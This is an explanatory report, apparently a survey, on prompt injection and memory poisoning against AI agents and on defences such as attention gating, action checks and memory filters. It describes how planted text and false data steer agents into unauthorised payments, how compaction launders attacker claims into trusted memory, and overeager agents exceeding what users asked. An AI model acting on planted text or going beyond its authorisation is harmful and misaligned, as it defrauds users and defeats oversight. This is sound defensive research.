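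Training a model to follow such a ranking is also hard. Guo and colleagues warn that a model can learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, so their training included harmless requests that look forbidden. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84% to 94% after they trained it against an attacking model that kept revising its attempts. But OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), its explanation of its published rules for model behaviour, that "no training process can cover everything", and the sound part of the inseparability theorem supports much the same conclusion.

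### Giving data a separate channel

Other researchers have changed the model itself so that the surrounding software supplies each token's role as a separate input, which a document's author can't forge by typing something. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shifts each token's embedding by a learned vector that depends on the token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead applies a fixed rotation to each data token's embedding, taking its numbers two at a time and turning each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The word "pay" then enters the model as one vector in the clerk's request and a different one in the supplier's document.

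They fine-tuned several small models this way on ordinary examples, without any attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction among the instructions or in the data, and gave a high score to models that obeyed it only when it was among the instructions. ASIDE scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than standard models that had special markers and a written explanation of the boundary. Averaged across the models, it cut the success of planted instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. When Zverev and colleagues gave planted text the unrotated embeddings, a model obeyed it almost twice as often, which is good evidence that the rotation caused the improvement.

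Pant and colleagues cite ASIDE as the kind of separation their theorem requires, but ASIDE's results are far from perfect prevention. ASIDE labels the tokens at the start, and the later layers still have to learn how to use the labels.

ASIDE did much worse in an agent. In October 2026, Shilov, Yang and colleagues found in *Heads of Security* that GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, almost entirely lost its ability to call tools when they adapted ASIDE to it. Zverev and colleagues had limited their work to single exchanges, so a version designed for agents might do better.

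Shilov and colleagues propose controlling attention instead. A model has many attention heads, units that each set how much one position in the text draws on the others. Each head learns one multiplier between 0 and 1 for trusted text and another for untrusted text. If a head would otherwise give equal weight to the clerk's request and a planted instruction, multipliers of 1 and 0.1 give the request about 91% of the weight. Other heads can still attend to the document normally, so the assistant can find the amount due. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has about 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 numbers.

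They tested these gates with adaptive attacks, including one in which a second model learns by trial and error to write injections for a particular target. The strongest attackers succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended GPT-OSS-20B, 85% against a version fine-tuned with a leading defence called SecAlign, and 10% against the gated version. For Llama-3.3-70B the figures were 99%, 82% and 1%. The gates were less effective against attackers with full access to the model's weights, who still reached a 50% success rate but needed about three times as much computing to do so.

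The gates can also make an agent less useful. On one agent benchmark, the gated Llama completed 18% of its tasks and the original 34%, although the two performed roughly the same on the others. When the researchers asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag suspicious instructions, the gated version flagged 3% of them and the original 11%. A model that attends less to planted text may also be worse at warning its user about it.

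These are the best results so far for separation inside a model, and they are strong evidence that architecture can lower the risk. But the gates never close completely, so planted text can still influence what the agent does. Shilov and colleagues say that their method is not an end-to-end defence. It doesn't decide which sources deserve trust, and some tasks require an agent to follow instructions it finds, for example when it installs a software package. Christodorescu and colleagues add that an agent can't learn to use a tool unless the tool's documentation changes its behaviour. The SQL placeholder avoids this difficulty because a supplier's name never needs to be a command.

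### Guarantees outside the model

The inseparability theorem covers only control decisions that the model makes itself. Suppose the clerk's payment software accepts transfers only to accounts on a list that the assistant cannot edit. A planted instruction may still cause the assistant to request a transfer to the attacker, but the software will reject the request however the document is worded. The software compares the account number with the list without interpreting any text, so its reliability doesn't depend on the model's.

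The guarantee applies only to transfers, so the assistant could still give the clerk a misleading summary or propose paying a listed supplier twice. The guarantee also depends on how the office maintains the list. If someone updates the list from suppliers' documents without checking them, an attacker can get an account onto it by sending an invoice.

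## Why is an agent's goal hard to protect during a task?

Software can enforce a list of approved accounts because someone has written the list in a form that software can compare with a transfer. The clerk instead states her goal in a sentence, such as "prepare this week's supplier payments", which joins the other text in the context window. The sentence stays there unchanged, but the model interprets it again at each step, and a new document can change that interpretation. In a typical agent, nothing outside the model compares the next action with what she asked for.

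*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, contrasts an agent with an Android app. The app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets a new job whenever someone types a request, and the job can change halfway through. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to post a comment saying that the work is done on issue 745 on GitLab, a code-hosting site. A strict policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change while the context window already holds text that strangers wrote. Clearing the window first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

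A simple defense is to repeat the user's request after every tool result. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents under attack, found that this lowered the rate of successful hijacks only from 37.8% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and raised it from 20.6% to 23.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The repeated request is still only text, and the model can give more weight to other text.

### A hijack through permitted tools

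Suppose the clerk lets her assistant read invoices, look up suppliers, correct supplier records and prepare payments. She asks it to prepare the payments due. One invoice contains a planted passage about an old unpaid balance. The assistant looks the supplier up in the ledger, as a careful bookkeeper would. It changes the supplier's bank details, which she has let it do before. It then prepares the week's payments, adds one for the old balance and lists them in a tidy report.

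The user had given the agent permission for every tool it used, and no single call looks odd. Only the reason for the extra payment is wrong, and a tool call doesn't include the reason it was made.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) distinguishes task alignment (whether the run as a whole serves the user's objective) from action alignment (whether each action does). A cooking assistant could suggest good recipes but violate action alignment by querying the user's medical records along the way.

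*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines 479 runs of Claude Code and Codex in which planted text achieved the attacker's aim while the agent carried on with its main task. In 81% of these runs the agent still completed the user's task, and in the rest it delivered an altered or shortened version. A finished report is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong. The researchers kept only successful attacks and left out runs in which the agent abandoned its task, so these figures don't measure how often such attacks work.

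### How AgentDojo measures a hijack

Researchers often measure hijacks with AgentDojo or with a benchmark derived from it. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, simulated an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, each with tools that read and change stored data. They wrote 97 tasks for users, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, and 27 goals for attackers, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gave

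40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases

In each case, the planted text is somewhere the agent will read during the task, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the stored data to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

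They reported three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which it carries out the attacker's goal. In 2024, models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairings, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

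Each case is a single, usually short session. Li and colleagues found an average of 3.49 steps per task, and only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan. Their own benchmark has 60 user tasks and 560 cases, with an average of 7.1 steps. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction that the agent has to find and follow.

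*AgentLAB* (2026) tests attacks that unfold over many steps. *ROPE* (2026) describes one of its tests, in which the attacker's goal is spread across an inbox, a calendar and some files, with harmless-looking explanations in between. No single tool output looks hostile, and defences designed for one-step injections don't reliably stop the attack. Liu and colleagues collected even longer runs, of about 25 tool calls each. They labelled individual actions as well as whole runs, so they can study when a defence should have intervened.

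### Instructions the user wants followed

The clerk may tell her assistant to "do what this ticket says", which it couldn't do if it ignored every instruction in documents. Even without such a request, she would expect it to follow an invoice's instruction to include a reference number with the payment.

Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that reads a GitLab issue to summarise it, learns that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. Untrusted text has changed the agent's task, and the user is better off. They argue that such a change differs from an unwanted injection in its source and scope. That seems right, but it is hard to turn into a rule. A request for a reference number and a request to pay a different account can come from the same invoice, so the source doesn't distinguish them. Distinguishing them by scope requires already knowing that account numbers matter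 more than reference numbers.

Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks when filters screened out suspected injections. Without any attack, it completed 53% of their tasks. It completed 0% with one filter and 10% with another, because the filters could not distinguish helpful outside instructions from hostile ones. Every task in this benchmark depends on a helpful instruction, so the loss would be smaller in an office where most documents contain none.

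### What the request leaves out

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much each request leaves to outside content. Some requests state everything, such as a change of address that includes the new address. Others name the action but leave the details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". In the most open ones, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list, the document decides what the agent does. They then measured how often AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against agents with no defence:

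| What the request leaves open | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3% | 36.2% |
| Details of the action | 63.9% | 54.6% |
| The action itself | 87.5% | 83.3% |

Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand, and the groups probably differ in other ways, so the wording of the request may not explain the whole gap. Even when the request was complete (top row), both models obeyed planted text more than a third of the time.

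The clerk could specify every payment herself, but she'd have to read each invoice to find the amount and the account, which is most of the work. Another approach is to translate her request into a formal policy that software can enforce. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that a correct policy must allow and forbid the same actions as the request in every state the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request is ambiguous. A rule against sharing sensitive data, for instance, depends on what counts as sensitive. If a language model does the translation and gets it wrong, the software will enforce the wrong policy.

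### Steering by data alone

One attack that Liu and colleagues collected gave the agent a false reason to act. The agent was reconciling a shop's refunds. Without the attack, it issued two refunds and noted that the shop had already refunded another order. With the attack, the response to the first refund included an added passage with the false claim that the earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against the shop's genuine records, and they matched. It then issued a third refund, of $3,612.59, and recorded it in its report as a correction.

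A genuine report of a bounced refund could read exactly the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian raised this difficulty with their example of a refund approval sent by email. Better separation of instructions from data wouldn't help much here.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can use a document. It can copy a value, such as the amount of a refund, or base a decision on the document, such as whether to pay a refund at all. They consider copying ordinary work and are more suspicious of decisions based on a document. But forbidding such decisions outright would stop an agent from paying invoices, because an invoice is itself a reason to pay someone.

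### Comparing each action with the request

Some agents now have a separate check that compares each proposed action with the user's request before the action takes effect. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026) define what such a check should look for in *When Actions Go Off-Task*. An action is aligned if the agent takes it to serve the user's instruction and nobody else's, it has no unauthorised or unwanted consequences, and it can reasonably count as contributing to the task. An action can meet this definition even if it is inefficient or fails.

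The designs differ mostly in what information the check receives. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model that vets the actions of Google's browsing agent. It receives information about the proposed action but no raw web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If the second model vetoes an action, the agent has to plan again.

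*PlanGuard* (2026) uses a separate planner that reads only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the expected actions. The system blocks any tool that isn't on the list. If the tool is on the list but its parameters differ, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's intent. For the clerk, such a planner could list a payment but not the account number, so the model would have to judge a number that isn't in her request. *AgentTracer* (2026) fills such gaps only from sources the user has authorised. But if she tells the assistant to pay according to the invoice, the invoice is an authorised source, and the system would presumably accept a false account number in it.

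Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not tool results, which may contain planted text, or the agent's own explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. Anthropic also tried withholding the user's messages. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

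On 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, covers work on a proposed code change but doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Ambiguous requests can also lead the classifier to block wanted work. It stops an agent told to "clean up old branches" from deleting branches on the shared server, although some users will have meant that. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a similar warning about ambiguous requests from the product's documentation and prefers deterministic limits on files and network access.

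A later test gives little evidence of how much auto mode protects Claude models, because they resisted almost every attack without it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode on, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with it off. Attacks succeeded more often against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own automatic review. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks aimed at the newer models might have done better.

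### Letting the check read the evidence

A check that covers only the request and the action would probably allow the fraudulent refund, because issuing refunds was the agent's job. Liu and colleagues therefore give their check the whole record up to the pending action. The check breaks the action into parts, such as the recipient, the amount and the decision to pay at all. For each part, a language model identifies the text that supplied the value and the text that prompted the decision, and ordinary code confirms that the quoted passages exist. The check blocks the action if an untrusted source has materially changed one of these parts without support from the user's request and has also either steered the decision without authority or contradicted other evidence.

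To test the check, they took the 479 attacked runs and a clean run of the same task for each, and extracted 3,112 messages and tool calls that had a lasting or outside effect. They labelled 1,140 of these as actions to block, because the planted text had caused them and they advanced the attacker's aim. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, the check caught 86% of these actions. It wrongly blocked 6% of the others in the Claude Code runs and 8% in the Codex runs. The strongest competing defence, ARGUS, caught 44% and wrongly blocked 33% in the Claude Code runs, and caught 47% and wrongly blocked 16% in the Codex runs. ARGUS caught fewer partly because it doesn't assess final messages. On tool calls alone, it caught 75% in the Claude Code runs and 78% in the Codex runs, but wrongly blocked 48% and 20%.

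A much simpler rule blocks any action that draws on text an attacker could have written. In tests, it blocked between 84% and 100% of the actions that should have passed, because ordinary work relies on the same files and messages.

Even a low error rate per action adds up over a task. The full check withheld a finished result in 8% to 14% of the clean runs. Its performance also depends heavily on the model behind it. With GPT-5.5, it caught only 68% of the attack's actions in the Codex runs. In one group of office tasks, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but instructions loaded with the agent's tools required it to write one. The benchmark counted these writes as harmless. The GPT-5.5 version blocked 86 of the 91 actions in that group that should have passed by the benchmark's labels, though it isn't clear that the check was wrong.

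Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their check misses steering disguised as data if nothing in the record contradicts it. If the clerk's files contain a supplier's old account number, the check can detect that the invoice gives a different one. A new supplier has no earlier number on file to compare. The check also processes the attacker's text, and Liu and colleagues did not test attacks aimed at the check itself.

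### Drift with no attacker

An agent can also depart from the user's goal when nobody has planted instructions. Anthropic distinguishes injections from overeager behaviour, in which the agent goes further than the user would approve, and from honest mistakes about what an action will affect. In one internal incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

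Sometimes investigators can't tell from an action alone whether an agent drifted from its goal or was hijacked. Liu and colleagues attribute an action to the attacker if the agent would not have proposed the same effect without the planted text. They had a clean run of every task to compare, but still required evidence linking the action to the planted text, because a difference between two runs doesn't establish the cause. An office that finds a strange payment doesn't have a clean run to compare.

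A check can block a bad action without knowing its cause, but drift, in which an agent strays from its goal without an attacker's involvement, seems harder to catch than a hijack. Ning and colleagues had people label 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 followed planted instructions and 438 had no attacker behind them. The team's check, using GPT-5.1 Thinking, found 77% of the misaligned actions, and 90% of its alarms were correct. For two older checks with the same model, only 61% and 56% of the alarms were correct. The hijacks were the easiest to identify because the planted instructions were visible on the screen.

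That advantage may not extend to attacks that use false data, which contain no visible instruction and can look like an honest mistake. The researchers also created some of the drift by inserting plausible detours into normal runs, so natural drift may be easier or harder to find.

The cause still matters after a check blocks the action. If the assistant drifted, the clerk may only need to word her request more clearly. But if a document hijacked the assistant and she mistakes this for drift, the document stays in the folder, where the assistant can read it again next week.

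## How does untrusted text become trusted memory?

By the time someone deletes that document, the assistant may have copied the false account number into its notes. The note stays, probably with no record of where the number came from. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels through which text can pass from an agent's context window into its long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines the words the agent stores.

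### Four write channels

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction. If the clerk tells her assistant to remember that a supplier has moved, it stores what she said without evaluating it. Her sentence both triggers the write to memory and supplies the content. A sentence in a supplier's document can do the same if the model mistakes it for a request from her. The assistant then stores the document's words as the clerk's wishes, and their real source is lost.

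A system prompt may also contain a standing rule, such as to save anything relevant or important. The agent can then save something from anything it reads, and the model judges what qualifies and how to word it. An account number is relevant to someone who pays suppliers, so the false one can enter the notes even though the document contains no instruction. When the model writes the note, it can't reliably tell who supplied which claim, so the source is lost.

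Compaction can also write to memory. When the history reaches a length limit or the session ends, some agents summarise it and keep the summary. The summarising prompt and the model determine what survives, and a claim from a document may end up beside the clerk's own instructions with nothing to tell them apart. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in 2025 on an agent built with Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. Text planted in a web page entered the agent's summary of the session and persisted into later sessions, where it could make the agent leak the user's conversations. Unit 42 considers this a case of the wider, unsolved problem of prompt injection rather than a flaw in Bedrock itself.

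Finally, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable skill. They may do this when the task involved a new sequence of steps, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user. The agent writes down the steps it judges worth repeating, but not who suggested them. If the assistant confirmed bank details on an outside website because of an instruction in a supplier's document, the skill for the monthly payment run may include that step.

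### Where compaction loses the source

Other researchers have traced how compaction loses the record of where text came from. They mostly studied coding agents, which compact a long session and then continue it, so the summary doesn't have to outlast the session. An agent that saves its summaries for later would save the same errors.

*Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) tested the summarising code and prompts of nine coding agents. Five turn the whole conversation into plain text before summarising it, and mark each message's role only with a text label that outside content can imitate. With these agents, the summary recorded a planted approval as the user's own in 87% to 100% of tests. The other four keep the role in a separate field, and the same attack never succeeded against them. All nine ran on the same three models, so the difference came from the software around the model.

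An agent that records a false approval does not always act on it. In a small follow-up with one of the five vulnerable agents, the model acted on the false approval in all five runs when the history was short, and in two of five when it was about ten times longer. It acted on a genuine approval from the user exactly as often, so a false approval in the summary had the same effect as a real one.

In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found another loss that occurs after the model has written the summary. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the software inserted the summary as a user message. Codex, one of the four agents that resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack, may correctly attribute a claim to a document in its summary, but the software still labels the whole summary as coming from the user.

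This matters if other software relies on that role. Progent, for example, uses a language model to derive a list of permitted actions from the user's request. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new list for each request, which is not its default. In their test, a user states the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The notice gives a different account number, as plain data. After compaction, the user asks to pay the rent. Progent permitted a payment to the notice's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%) when it worked from the summary, and in none when it worked from the user's own words. With a newer model writing the list, the rate for the summary fell to 59%.

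The summarising models were much better at spotting planted instructions than planted data. Recent models wrote 220 summaries that kept the attacker's account number or address from a planted instruction, and 219 of these marked it as suspicious. When the attacker supplied the account number as ordinary data, the models mostly left it unmarked.

Fei and colleagues explain the difference with a theorem about any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that the system accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from the attacker's record. Then

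p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

where P_L and P_A are the distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases, and TV is the total variation distance between them. If the attacker's notice looks exactly like a landlord's, the distance is 0 and the system has to accept both equally often. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about the refund email is a case of this kind. A planted instruction is easier to spot because genuine notices don't give orders to a language model.

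### Nine weaknesses

Dash and colleagues list nine weaknesses that let attackers use the write channels. They assign two to the model, two to the prompts and five to the software around them:

| Layer | Weakness | Channels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Confuses data with instructions | Explicit instruction |
| Model | Loses track of which source supplied a claim | Standing policy, compaction |
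| Prompt | Gives a vague rule about what to save | Standing policy |
| Prompt | Asks for a summary without separating trusted from untrusted sources | Compaction |
| Software | Has no check between the decision to save and the memory store | All except skills |
| Software | Puts every source into one context window | All except skills |
| Software | Lets outside text bring on compaction by filling the window | Compaction |
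| Software | Saves new skills without inspecting them | Skills |
| Software | Revises skills after use and treats every step that ran without error as sound | Skills |

The last weakness can make a poisoned skill worse with use. A step that sends data to an attacker may run without error, so the agent keeps it, and later steps may come to depend on its output.

Developers write the prompts and the software, so they could in principle fix seven of the nine without a better model. The agents that keep roles in a separate field show that such a fix can work. But some of these fixes are hard to build. A check on notes before they enter the memory store needs something to compare each note with, because the false account number looks as plausible as the real one.

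### Poisoning a document store

An attacker who can get a page into a document store the agent searches doesn't need any of the four channels. The agent never decides to save the page; a colleague may have uploaded it, or software may have copied it from a shared mailbox.

The search ranks passages by their similarity to the question, not by their reliability. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes the same weakness in agent memory, where a convincing planted entry can rank as high as a genuine one. A large store offers less protection than one might expect, because a false passage only has to match the questions the attacker cares about. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) tested such attacks by adding false passages, written for particular questions, to two Wikipedia collections of about 2.7 million and 5.2 million passages.

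How a poisoned passage reaches the model also depends on the search system. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compared designs that use only the top results with one that takes the first 100 and adds every other passage from the same articles, typically about 2,600 passages in all. In the larger design, a poisoned passage outside the first 100 can still reach the model if another passage from the same article is among them.

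Even when the software retrieves poisoned text, the model may ignore it. *CodePoisonRAG* (2026), which studies agents that search for code examples, counts an attack as successful only if the software retrieves the poisoned example and the model's own code then contains the intended flaw. The model sometimes repairs or avoids the flaw.

A low attack success rate can also mislead. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with and without poisoning, and with and without a defence. The defences prevented some attacks, but they also introduced the attacker's answer in some cases where it had not appeared without them. A single success rate combines these effects, and changing how answers are judged can change which defence scores best.

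### How often poisoning works from start to finish

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, that tests memory poisoning in two stages. It contains 3,240 cases covering seven kinds of task, including email, calendars and web browsing. In each case, an agent reads planted text while performing a task. After the session ends, a separate language model checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's statement or a paraphrase of it. If so, the researchers open a new session, ask a related question and check whether the stored statement affects the agent's response.

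Dash and colleagues tested two open-source personal assistants, OpenClaw and HERMES, with default settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's statement got into the assistant's memory, which happened on average in 34.25% of attempts for OpenClaw and 66.67% for HERMES. When it did, the statement affected the later session in 17.40% of cases for OpenClaw and 64.70% for HERMES.

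The second pair of rates leaves out every failed write, so neither pair shows how often the whole attack works. For that, one has to multiply:

P(write and influence) = P(write) × P(influence, given a write)

The benchmark's six attack classes differ a good deal at each stage, so it is best to multiply within each class before averaging:

| What the planted text does | OpenClaw: write | OpenClaw: influence | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: write | HERMES: influence | HERMES: both |
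|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the agent to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Asks for a save after a routine reply from the user | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repeats a claim so that a summary keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| States a plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
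| Describes a past success that never happened | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Adds a bad step to a task that becomes a skill | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average, with equal weights | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

The whole attack thus succeeds about 5% of the time against OpenClaw, which doesn't create skills in this way, and about 43% against HERMES. Writes succeed roughly twice as often against HERMES as against OpenClaw, but complete attacks succeed roughly eight times as often.

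The clerk's false account number belongs in the fourth row. It succeeded in about one in 200 attempts against OpenClaw and more than one in four against HERMES. Planted text of this kind contains no suspicious wording, and prompt-injection detectors miss much of it. OpenClaw did well here because it seldom saved such claims, not because it detected that they were false.

These figures come from one model, and another might save or use memories differently. For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers placed the planted text beside the user's request in a block labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it. The label might make the agent more careful than it would be in practice. But the question in the later session was always about the poisoned subject, which favours the attacker.

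Attackers can plant memories more easily in agents that save more. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested agents that tend to keep every interaction and found that about 98% of planted memories were stored and about 60% later took effect.

### Useful memory and safe memory

Both agents in the benchmark used the same model, so the gap between them comes from their design. Dash and colleagues attribute it mainly to two choices. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, which helps explain why it saved so many false facts. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves a memory only when the agent searches for it. A false note in HERMES is therefore already in the prompt when the user asks a question. The researchers didn't test the two choices separately, so their results don't show how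 much each contributed.

Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for this part of HERMES, confirms most of this account. The agent saves preferences, corrections and completed work unprompted, and a background process reviews conversations for anything else worth keeping. The notes are limited to 2,200 characters. According to the documentation, nothing compacts automatically, although Dash and colleagues describe the limit as a compaction threshold that hostile text can easily reach. If a new note doesn't fit, the agent has to shorten or remove old ones itself, so it could still drop a true note and keep a false one.

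By November 2026 the documentation also described a scan that blocks notes matching known attack patterns. The scan would probably not stop a note that only gives an account number. A user can require approval for each note, but this setting is off by default.

The reasons for this design are easy to see. Nous Research says users complain most often about an agent that promised to remember something and had forgotten it by the next session. An assistant that asks before saving anything, or that fails to look up a note it already has, saves the clerk less work. Dash and colleagues conclude that the choices that make memory useful over long tasks also make it easier to poison. This seems right, but they didn't test whether OpenClaw's caution made it worse at remembering what its users wanted.

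A small experiment shows how hard it can be to design a memory filter that is neither too strict nor too lenient. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, gave each candidate memory a trust score and stored only those that scored high enough. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which kept out poisoned entries but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, including 54 poisoned entries that had all received the highest possible score.

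### What a 95% success rate means

Some of the best-known results on memory poisoning come from MINJA, an attack described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It targets agents that save worked examples of past requests and retrieve the most similar ones to guide new work. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users all share one memory, a situation that Dash and colleagues exclude. The attacker's requests lead the agent to save examples containing a false substitution, such as one patient's records in place of another's. A later user who asks about one patient may then get the other's data.

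Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and general questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's requests planted the poison by getting the agent to produce the false reasoning, and 76.8% of later requests about the victim led to the false result. The second figure comes closer to measuring harm. It already covers the whole attack, because the researchers counted every later request, whether or not the earlier injections had worked.

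The agents began with either four genuine records or none. Other users' requests added more, but none about the victim. This start is unusually favourable to an attacker, because a hospital would normally have genuine records of a patient whom its staff often look up.

Sunil and colleagues retested the attack on a medical-records agent in January 2026. When the agent's memory was empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They then gave the agent six genuine memories, two of them about the same patient. The success rate fell to 6.67% for GPT-4o-mini and 0% for Llama.

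The two models seem to have resisted in different ways. GPT-4o-mini's injection rate fell from 100% to 26.67%, which Sunil and colleagues explain by saying that the software now tended to retrieve genuine records instead of poisoned ones. Llama's injection rate stayed above 99%, but the model followed the genuine examples. The paper uses "injection" to mean retrieval in the first case and acceptance into memory in the second, so the two rates aren't comparable. Llama's result still shows that injection rate is a poor measure of harm, since nearly every attempt counted as a successful injection but none produced the wrong answer.

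The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more memories. With ten per request instead of three, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 27% against Llama. Doubling the number of poisoned requests from two to four had made little difference, so the number of memories retrieved mattered more. A developer might increase it to make an agent better informed.

The retest used only one pair of patients, one question and two modest models. It ranked memories by how many characters must change to turn one text into the other, a cruder method than most in current use. Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to become very difficult in a real hospital, with its millions of records. Dong and colleagues' tests give less reason to expect this. When they raised the number of other users' requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of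 medical records but stayed above 80% on another set and in the online shop.

The two studies are consistent if the protection comes mainly from genuine memories about the same subject rather than from the size of the memory. In that case, the clerk's assistant would be hardest to mislead about a supplier it has paid for years, because its notes already contain the right account number. It would have no such protection for a new supplier, whose first invoice may be the false one.

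## Why are poisoned memories hard to trace and remove?

Suppose the assistant saved the false account number in January, when the supplier was new. It prepares payments to that account in February and March, and the clerk approves both. In April the supplier phones to ask about two unpaid invoices.

The clerk looks through the March session and finds nothing wrong. Her request was ordinary, the invoice was genuine, and the assistant took the account number from its notes, as it had for other suppliers. The note came from a document that arrived in January, which she may have deleted since. She has no particular reason, from reading the note, to open the January session.

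Software that monitors one session at a time has the same difficulty. The January log shows the assistant reading a document and saving an account number, but no payment. The March log shows a payment to the account on file. Someone has to read the two logs together to find the fraud. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, attributes the danger of poisoned memory to this separation between planting and use.

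Scanning the stored notes may not help much either. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), groups of agents read toxic messages and compressed what they read into summaries. A toxicity classifier rated at least 99% of the summaries clean, yet the agents' later replies were more toxic than when they had read a neutral message.

### The "Hidden in Memory" experiments

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) followed delayed attacks from the first document to the later session, testing six models that were current in May 2026. The attacker was an outsider, as in Dash and colleagues' study, and controlled one document that the user gave to the assistant.

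The researchers paired 700 documents, including news articles, court rulings and code, with false memories for the assistant to save. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or circumstances, such as a favourite brand or a medical condition. The other 200 concerned how an agent should act, such as where to send exported files. The documents contained planted instructions to save the memories, so the study doesn't show how often an assistant would save a false fact without such an instruction. The researchers counted a save only if the stored text kept the attacker's meaning.

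For 400 of the false memories, the researchers then opened a new session without the document. Half of the new requests were on a related subject. A separate model chose which stored memories to load. The researchers put the false memory in place before this stage so that they had enough cases even for models that rarely saved one. They multiplied the rates of storage, retrieval and use to get the success rate of the whole attack.

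For GPT-5.4, with memories about the user and related requests, this gives 94.0% × 95.7% × 45.6% = 41.0%. The model nearly always saved the false memory but acted on it less than half the time. The storage columns below cover all 700 cases, with models that save their own memories. The other two columns cover related requests only:

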